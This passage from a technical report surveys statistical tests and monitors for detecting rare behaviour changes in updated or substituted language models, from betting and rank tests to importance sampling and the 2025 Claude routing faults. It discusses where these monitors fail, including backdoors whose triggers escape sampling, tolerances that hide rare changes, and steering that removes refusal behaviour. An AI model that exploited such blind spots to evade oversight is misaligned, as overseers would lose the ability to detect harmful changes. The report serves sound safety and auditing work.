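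The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three original models, but each was tested in only 24 runs. A test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce no false positives in 24 runs about 29% of the time (own calculation), so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the measurement. The small number of runs also limits the comparison with a repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gave false positives in two of 24 runs (8.3%) on each of two models.

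### Tolerating small changes

Any real update changes a model somewhat, and an exact test will eventually detect the change. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, written τ here because ε already stands for the affected fraction. In step 3 they divide the multiplier by exp(τ), which slightly lowers the wealth at every prompt, so the wealth grows in the long run only if the models differ by more than τ. This difference is the largest gap between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce.

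The developer can choose the tolerance τ by measuring a difference known to be acceptable. For toxicity, the researchers used the difference between Llama3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which gave τ = 0.0038. They then tested five versions of Llama3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation. At low tolerances, the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of the five, trained partly to describe code and spot stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

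A translation experiment shows how strongly the test's results depend on τ, which the researchers set to the difference that a better prompt makes. For Llama3 8B, τ was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Better prompting made a much larger difference for the 70B version, so τ was 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference from a larger multilingual model within 600 prompts, although that model's average translation score was about 55% higher (own calculation).

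Collecting more samples doesn't help the test detect changes rarer than the tolerance τ. Since φ stays between −½ and ½, changing a fraction ε of the outputs moves its average by less than ε. Any change that affects less than a fraction τ of the outputs is therefore within the tolerance, however harmful the changed outputs are. With τ = 0.0038, the test can flag a change in one answer in 1,000 at most 5% of the time, even after a billion prompts (own calculation).

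Without the tolerance, betting can work well for rare behaviour. Suppose the old model never produces toxic answers, and φ has the best possible values from the start. Then each toxic answer from the new model nearly doubles the wealth, and prompts on which both answers are ordinary leave it unchanged. Five toxic answers take the wealth past 20, and a permutation test with a perfect judge also needed five. At ε = 0.001, the betting test therefore needs the same number of prompts, about 6,700, for 80% power.

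In practice, φ has to be learned from data. If φ learned everything it needed from the first toxic answer, but that answer added no evidence to the test, the test would need six toxic answers and about 7,900 prompts (own calculations). A real network would need more, because it learns little from one example and mistakes chance differences between ordinary scores for real ones.

### What a single score gains and loses

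A single score removes the noise from all other dimensions, as knowing the direction of the shift did in the earlier 1,024-coordinate example.

But a score doesn't prevent dilution by itself. Suppose ordinary answers have an average toxicity score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one in 1,000 of the altered model's answers scores 0.9 instead. The average then rises by only 0.0008, and detecting the change by comparing averages takes about 190,000 answers from each model. If ordinary answers never score above 0.6, counting the answers above that level takes only about 6,700 answers from each model (own calculation).

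The betting test can learn to use such a cut-off because φ can take any shape. Richter and colleagues give the example of a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have mean 1 and variance 1. If scores below 0 are unsafe, about 16% of outputs from the normal distribution are unsafe and none from the Poisson (own calculation). A comparison of means or variances would miss this difference.

The main drawback is that the developer must choose the behaviour in advance, as with a judge. Classifier errors can also slow detection. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores increased the number of samples the test needed, although detection rates eventually reached the same level. That experiment used checkpoints with broad changes, but noise that occasionally makes a harmless answer look toxic would do more damage when toxic answers are rare.

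The betting test can also use several scores at once if φ takes a short list of numbers instead of one. This covers more behaviours, but the network must learn more from the same few changed answers. A single tolerance also applies to the whole list. To give each behaviour its own tolerance, the developer would have to run separate tests and divide the false positive rate among them.

### Substituting a model for part of the requests

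Most of these experiments compare one whole model with another. Studies of partial substitution are closer to the mixture model of a rare shift. In their setup, a provider answers a fraction ε of requests with a cheaper model and the rest with the advertised one. The answers the customer receives then follow (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the advertised model's distribution and R is the cheaper model's.

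Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed saved answers from the full-precision and 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They varied the 8-bit share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and ran the Hamming test 100 times on each mixture. When the share was down to 20%, power had fallen to about 5%, the same as the false positive rate.

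The ε² dilution of the squared MMD predicts roughly this. The next table starts from the 77.4% median power that Gao and colleagues measured and calculates what mixing would do to it (own calculation, assuming normal noise that doesn't depend on the share):

| Share of answers from the altered model | Power with 250 answers per model | Answers per model needed to restore 77% power |
|---|---|---|
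| 100% | 77% | 250 |
| 80% | 46% | 390 |
| 60% | 22% | 690 |
| 40% | 10% | 1,600 |
| 20% | 6% | 6,250 |

In the earlier experiments, power was more than 77% for the 70-billion-parameter models at full substitution. But even if the starting signal were twice as strong, power at a 20% share would be about 7%, which Cai and colleagues could not have distinguished from 5% with 100 runs.

Their results for smaller models are harder to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who had reported power of 79%, 8% and 30% for 8-bit versions of Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The later tests had power below 20% for quantised versions of all three, even when every answer came from the altered model. Both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, but a different draw of prompts could explain part of the gap, given how much results differed between English and French extracts.

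Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers' accuracy on 1,000 further answers per version ranged from 48.7% to 51.7% across 32 comparisons. Guessing has a standard deviation of 1.1 points at that sample size, so none of these results is clearly above chance (own calculation). In earlier work, a classifier of the same kind had distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Since the classifiers failed even with full substitution, they are unlikely to detect a substitution that affects only a small share of answers.

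### A test based on ranks

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the model under test. The auditor must be able to run the original model. The test has four steps:

1. Collect one answer to each prompt from the model under test and several from the original.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the original model. The score uses each token's place in the original model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages over the answer.
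3. Record what share of the original model's answers to that prompt score lower.
4. Check whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, and their test had much higher power than the Hamming test. This comparison favours their test, since the Hamming test had only 12% power with 250 answers, even at full substitution. But they also report higher power in all their other settings, including fine-tuned models, hidden instructions and complete replacements.

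The rank test is also better suited to behaviour that only certain prompts trigger, because 10,000 answers from the new model can cover 10,000 different prompts. The Hamming test covers fewer prompts with the same number of answers, because it compares answers to the same prompt and so needs several for each.

The method still suffers from dilution because its last step, the Cramér–von Mises test, adds up deviations over the whole range from 0 to 1. Even if every changed answer were more surprising than all of the original model's answers, the test would need about 2 million prompts for 80% power at ε = 0.001 (own calculation).

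Looking only at the highest ranks would help, but the number of reference answers limits how much. If the auditor collects 100 reference answers per prompt, about 99 of every 10,000 ordinary answers will outrank all 100 by chance. Ten changed answers would add only one standard deviation to that count. Telling changed answers from ordinary ones by rank alone would take thousands of reference answers per prompt (own calculation).

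### Tool choices

*AgentProv* tests which tool a model chooses. Each of its 20 templates gives a model a neutral request and several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs. The order of the tools changes at random. The auditor runs each template 50 times on each model and compares how often the models choose each tool, using a permutation test that shuffles labels only within a template.

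With these 1,000 calls per model, the tool-choice test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 model versions and gave no false positives when it compared each version with itself. The text tests of Gao and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues also distinguished all 630 pairs. Unlike the rank test, the tool-choice test doesn't need the reference model's token probabilities, so it also works on closed models. It distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models.

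The tool-choice test's advantage appeared when a provider added its own system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see. This prompt changes the wording of the model's responses but not the underlying model. The tool-choice test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the Hamming test and 53% for the rank test.

*AgentProv* counts these reports as false positives because it aims to identify which model the provider runs. For a developer who wants to know whether the outputs have changed, the text tests were right, since a new system prompt changes the distribution of outputs. The tool-choice test avoids such reports by ignoring nearly everything in an answer, so it would also miss a dangerous change in the text.

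It would also be poor at detecting a rare change in the tool choices themselves. If one call in 1,000 changes, 37% of its samples contain no changed call. In the other samples, a changed call can stand out only if the old model's other choices are nearly constant. Suppose the old model always picks the same tool in one template and splits evenly between two tools in another. A single unusual choice in the first template adds 0.0008 to the squared difference in frequencies, while chance variation in the second adds 0.02 on average, 25 times as much (own calculation).

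### From hundreds of samples to millions

A few hundred answers were often enough in these experiments because most of the alterations affected nearly every output. Quantising the weights slightly changes the probabilities of almost all tokens, and fine-tuning on unsafe answers makes a model more toxic on many prompts. The results show that these tests work on real text without normal distributions or known covariances, but not that a few hundred answers would reveal a change confined to a few outputs.

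If only 1% of answers came from the altered model, the 250 answers needed from each model in the table above would rise to 2.5 million. At one answer in 1,000, they would rise to 250 million. These figures are this report's own extrapolation. They assume that the ε² dilution holds throughout and that the changed answers differ from ordinary ones as little as those of a quantised model do. If the change were more distinctive, with a squared MMD from ordinary answers ten times as large, 250,000 answers from each model would be enough at 1%.

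None of these experiments measured power at a rate of one answer in 1,000. The smallest nonzero share Cai and colleagues tried was 20%, 200 times that rate. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They regard this as a limitation of treating the audit as a hypothesis test, because the sample may never include such behaviour.

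## Controlled experiments: measuring the rate of a rare behaviour directly

Researchers have estimated rates far below one answer in 1,000 for a single named behaviour. Their methods estimate the probability that one model shows the behaviour, so a developer can apply them to the old and new models and compare the two rates.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The main evidence that a behaviour can be rare within the answers to a single prompt comes from Angell and colleagues, whose results for two of five models appeared in the first section. Their 313 requests ask for harmful help openly, without a jailbreak (wording designed to get round safety training). A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as harmful from 0.75 upwards. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer:

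| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests. In small samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 answers per request it had done so for more. A developer who compared the two on a few answers per request would have wrongly concluded that Llama was safer, at least by this measure.

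The measure counts requests, so it gives little information about ε, the share of all answers that are harmful. Suppose that for 74% of requests, model A gives a harmful answer three times in 10,000, and for the rest it never does. Its average rate is about 0.0002. If model B gives a harmful answer half the time for 1% of requests and never for the rest, its average rate is 0.005, over 20 times as high (own calculation). Model A is still the greater worry if users can repeat a request thousands of times, but model B is more worrying if they ask only once.

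A request that produces no harmful answers in 10,000 samples could still produce them at a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level (own calculation).

### Importance sampling

To see 100 harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about a million answers, and that covers only one request. Importance sampling cuts this cost by taking the answers from a different model, called the proposal, which misbehaves more often. Each harmful answer then gets a weight that corrects for how much more likely the proposal was to write it. For k answers x₁, …, x_k from the proposal, the estimate is

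estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the answer's probability under the target (the model whose rate the developer wants to measure), q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise.

In a small example, the target can give only two harmful answers, with a total probability of 0.001:

| Answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
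|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.00067 |
| All harmless answers | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed, since h = 0 |

Of 100 answers from the proposal, about 20 are A and 30 are B. The estimate is (20 × 0.004 + 30 × 0.00067)/100 = 0.001, which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 15% of the rate, and direct sampling would need about 43,000 answers to match that (own calculation).

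The result depends heavily on the proposal. Suppose it produces A only once in 1,000 answers and B in nearly half of them. The weight of A rises to 0.8. About 90% of samples of 100 answers then contain no A and give an estimate of about 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. This estimate also looks precise, because all the flagged answers have the same weight. Most of the other samples contain one A, which raises the estimate to 0.008. The estimates average 0.001 over many samples, but a developer has only one (own calculation). This could easily happen after an update if the new model misbehaves in a new way and the developer reuses the old model's proposal. The estimate would then probably miss the change.

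The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the target's rate of harmful answers, so a single answer would be enough to measure that rate. Nobody can sample from this ideal in practice, but developers can try to approximate it.

### How well it works on real models

Angell and colleagues build the proposal from the target by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it writes. They compute a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and remove part of it at every layer so that the model refuses less. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these are less like the target's own answers, and the weights become more uneven. Two other settings make the proposal more like the target. One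 blends the two models' next-token probabilities, and the other switches to the unsteered target after a chosen number of tokens. The researchers use 10% of the requests to search for the combination of settings that brings the proposal closest to the ideal, then use that proposal for all requests.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per request sampled from the proposal generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. It also worked on 20 leading questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

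The saving is far smaller than the 430-fold saving in the small example, probably because small differences between proposal and target multiply over a long answer. If the logarithm of p/q varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, 100 answers of 250 tokens carry as much information as about eight equally weighted answers (own calculation).

The agreement with direct sampling is good evidence for rates around 1 in 1,000 and weaker evidence below that. At 1 in 10,000, the reference sample contains one harmful answer on average, and a single harmful answer is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found nothing, so a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 entered the comparison only if its reference sample happened to contain a harmful answer, which made the direct estimate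 about ten times too high (own calculations). Their claim that 500 answers are enough to estimate a rate of the order of 1 in 10,000 therefore rests partly on the mathematics and not only on this comparison.

The method needs the target model's probability for every token of answers that another model wrote, and steering needs access to the weights. A developer has both for its own models, but a customer of a closed model has neither. Reweighting also doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate converges on the true rate plus about 0.0001.

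### The effect of wording

The rate estimated for one wording of a request poorly predicts the rate for another. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests and estimated the rate for each paraphrase. When they asked Phi-4 how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the paraphrase with the highest rate.

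Picking the worst of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so the effect of wording was checked directly on 100 requests, with 100 answers sampled for the original wording of each request and 100 for its worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, so most of the effect is real. A comparison of two models therefore has to average over many prompts, and should use the same prompts for both.

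### Forecasting from an evaluation set to deployment

Users send far more prompts than any evaluation set contains, and the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will usually be worse than the riskiest of 1,000. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how much worse, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory shows that the largest values from very different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and proceed as follows:

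1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The double logarithm is easier to follow in powers of ten. If p is written as 10⁻ᶻ, the line means that z shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so z falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is then z = 2.67 in 10,000 prompts, or a probability of 0.2%, and z = 1.78 in 100,000 prompts, or 1.7% (own calculation). In an ordinary test with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, almost certainly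 no answer would have shown the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

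The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were clearly better than forecasts from 100. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

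A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. It sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked whether a key ingredient or step appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. However, they covered at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale (own inference).

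The forecasts have no error bars and assume that deployment prompts resemble those in the evaluation set. They also rely on a smooth trend, which would not reveal a backdoor if the evaluation set lacked its trigger (own inference).

Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their own estimates of harm. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest rate among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. But if they split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. In that case, the experiment tested predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the response to new subjects.

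*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents' risk scores and also trains the agents to be forecastable. It repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set for the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment.

### Approaching the rare behaviour in steps

Another group of methods reaches a severe behaviour through milder forms of it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* does this for answers that run on for thousands of tokens:

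1. Send 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the longest tenth and note the length that separates them from the rest.
3. Vary the prompts behind them in small random steps, going back to the previous prompt whenever an answer falls short of that length, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the answers reach the length of interest, then multiply the shares.

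With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, a tenth of the answers in the first set exceeded 492 tokens, a tenth in the second exceeded 1,022, and a tenth in the third exceeded 2,243. In the fourth and last set, about 23% reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 6,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 answers, and sampling that many directly would have produced fewer than one that long on average (own calculation).

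In four settings where direct sampling was also feasible, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper makes no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

Step 3 relies on small changes, which are a problem for text because words are discrete. The method therefore starts from random vectors and uses a small "surrogate" language model to turn each into a string of 40 tokens. These strings are nothing like what users write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates more than fiftyfold. The paper therefore presents its probabilities as a way to compare models, and warns against reading them as frequencies in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem of discrete text by searching over a model's internal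 activations.

The gradual approach also works for many answers to one prompt. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects it using a rule that favours difficult text. A correction then removes the effect of that preference, as in importance sampling. With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their own size, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

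Both methods need a score that rises gradually towards the rare behaviour, as length and reading difficulty do. Where a judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest. A judge's graded harm score might work, but sabotaged code may have no milder form for the methods to start from.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples all answers from the original model, so it needs no proposal model. The method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. On safety-related tasks, the paper reports more efficient and more reliable estimates than direct sampling.

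### Comparing two models

These methods estimate a rate, with an error, for each of two models, for a behaviour and a set of prompts that the developer has specified. If the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change with 80% power by simply counting flagged answers requires about 190,000 answers from each model. If importance sampling reduces this by a factor of 10 to 20, between 10,000 and 19,000 are enough (own calculation).

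A developer with access to both models' weights can do better by using one proposal for both. Each answer then gets two importance weights, one for each model. In the small example above, suppose the new model writes answer A twice as often as the old one, which raises the rate of harmful answers to 0.0018, 1.8 times the old rate. If a sample of 100 contains 25 of each harmful answer instead of the expected 20 and 30, the two estimates are 17% and 20% too high, but their ratio is 1.86, only 3% off (own calculation). The errors largely cancel because both estimates use the same answers. For this to work, the proposal has to stay close to both models, which is harder after a large update.

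The ratio also depends on the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Qwen3.8-27B exceeded 20,000 tokens more often than Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with each of two surrogates, but the ratio was 55 with one and 13 with the other (own calculation). A reported ratio of 55 would therefore reflect the choice of surrogate as much as the difference between the models.

Errors matter far more when both rates are extrapolations. Suppose the developer forecasts the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability for each model, and the errors are normal when expressed in powers of ten. If 72% of forecasts are within one power of ten, the standard deviation is 0.93. Independent errors add as squares, so the ratio of two forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.93² + 0.93²), or 1.31 powers of ten. At a 5% false positive rate, the forecast ratio must exceed 1.645 × 1.31 = 2.15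 powers of ten, a factor of about 140. The next table compares this with measured rates (own calculations):

| How the developer obtained the two rates | Smallest ratio that counts as an increase |
|---|---|
| Direct count, 10,000 answers from each model, old rate 1 in 1,000 | about 2 |
| Importance sampling, same number of answers, tenfold saving | about 1.3 |
| Forecasts, 86% within a factor of ten | about 40 |
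| Forecasts, 72% within a factor of ten | about 140 |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Jones and colleagues used pairs of forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a given computing budget. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.93 would have given an accuracy of at least 94% (own calculation), so large errors must be more common than the table assumes.

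Giving both models the same evaluation prompts should help, because an unrepresentative set would then distort both forecasts in the same direction. If the errors in the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, the factor of 140 would fall to about 33 (own calculation). Even then, the forecasts would reveal an update that made the riskiest prompt 33 times more dangerous only half the time.

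## Observation: changes found and missed in live services

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had changed. Someone testing a live service usually learns what changed late, if at all. The 2025 faults in Anthropic's service are a useful exception, because the company later published what went wrong, when, and what share of requests was affected.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

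Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that affected its Claude models. In the first, which began on August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers. The share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

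The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. The third appeared the same week, when new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug, but Anthropic thought it had fixed the cause and removed the workaround.

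Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. The company deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, a month after the error began.

The routing error fits the mixture model of a rare shift closely, with ε = 0.008 at first and 0.16 at its peak. The next table shows how many misrouted answers 250 requests would have produced. It also gives estimated results for the Hamming test from the controlled experiments, assuming that misrouted answers differ from ordinary ones as much as a typical quantised or watermarked model's answers do (own calculations). The first row shows the peak on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude.

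| Share misrouted | Expected among 250 requests | Chance of none | Power of the Hamming test | Answers per model for 77% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.45 | 64% | 5% | 77 million |
| 0.8% | 2 | 13% | 5% | 3.9 million |
| 16% | 40 | practically zero | 6% | 9,800 |

Even in the first weeks, a sample of a few hundred requests would usually have included a misrouted one. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, any test would need at least about 170 requests, and a perfect judge would need about 840 from each version (own calculation). But misrouted answers were often only somewhat worse than normal, and no judge can reliably recognise such answers.

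These figures assume that the service routed each request independently, but the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If a tester had sent 300 requests as 30 conversations of ten turns, and the service had routed each conversation as a whole, the chance of no misrouted request at a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have been 79% instead of 9% (own calculation). Stickiness also made the complaints confusing, because some users had many misrouted messages while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

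### Why the company's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases each change to a small group of users first. Anthropic says these evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random noise alone could have hidden the routing error. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 80% correctly when requests are routed properly and 60% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points, while the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points from chance alone. Even in the worst hour, the expected fall would have been 3.2 points, which a comparison of two runs would have detected about 55% of the time (own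 calculation).

The third fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and it changed depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. A test on a separate server may therefore sample from a different distribution than the one customers receive. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, planned better tools for investigating user feedback, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The character test counts one behaviour specified in advance and identifies it nearly perfectly. It should catch the second fault if it returns, but it would not have caught the routing error.

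Some of these faults could have been found without a statistical test. Counting the short requests that arrived at the long-input servers would have exposed the routing error (own inference). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a piece of code against a known correct result. Such tests avoid sampling noise where a correct result exists, as it does for "find the most probable tokens".

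In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the company's products. Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default reasoning time and added an instruction to keep answers short. A bug also discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Internal evaluations again did not reproduce the problems at first, and user reports again led to the diagnosis. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop from the instruction to keep answers short.

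The idle-session bug behaves like a triggered behaviour, so a test suite that always starts fresh sessions would miss it. The changes also did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so a monitor that queried the API would not have detected them.

Users can supply much larger and more varied samples. One user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

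### Three monitors that watch from outside

Outsiders who want to detect such changes can see only what the endpoint returns. They also have to keep the cost of each test low if they want to run it hourly or daily.

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The log probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because the service processes each request alongside those of other users. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in each of two periods, then averages the absolute differences between the periods across tokens. It sets the threshold by permutation.

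In controlled tests on 290 altered models, with ten requests on each side of the comparison, the method had an average AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the chance that the statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The Hamming test reached 0.67 with 250 answers. Hourly monitoring with the method would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the Hamming test.

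The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and compared each window of 24 requests with the next. They didn't know when real changes happened, so they used a strict rule that flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the detected changes. The researchers contacted four about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method requires log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

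**Nearly tied tokens.** *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects changes from the output text alone. The method searches for prompts after which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the more probable token, but when two are nearly tied, small numerical fluctuations make it alternate between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always outputs the same token.

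Each check samples one token three times from each of five such prompts, which makes 15 tokens. If both tokens were equally likely before the change, three samples from one prompt would agree by chance a quarter of the time, and this would happen on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000 (own calculation). Once a change has broken all five ties, the samples agree on all five prompts in every check, so 15 tokens can be enough to detect it.

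The researchers found nearly tied prompts on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Two more may be related to another entry in the same changelog, although they occurred at other providers. The other five are unconfirmed.

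The **Stability Monitor**, built by Leshin and colleagues, uses 800 requests per fingerprint and compares each new fingerprint with a baseline using an energy distance on embeddings. It accumulates evidence across these comparisons until the total passes a threshold, then makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

To validate the monitor, the researchers altered a model on their own server while taking hourly fingerprints. The monitor detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and quantised weights at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. A small change that affects every answer can therefore take far more data to detect than one fingerprint provides.

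In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. In November, the monitor had compared providers of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, triggered a change event. The cause of this difference is unconfirmed. If DeepInfra was spreading requests over varied hardware, every alarm may have been correct, but a dangerous change there would have gone unnoticed among the other alarms.

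The confirmed detections were of a complete model replacement and a hardware change. They show that the monitors can find real changes, but neither was a rare behaviour shift.

### What the monitors would have made of the routing error

All three monitors average over requests, so dilution limits them when a fault affects only some requests. The following calculations apply their live settings to a fault like Anthropic's (own calculations):

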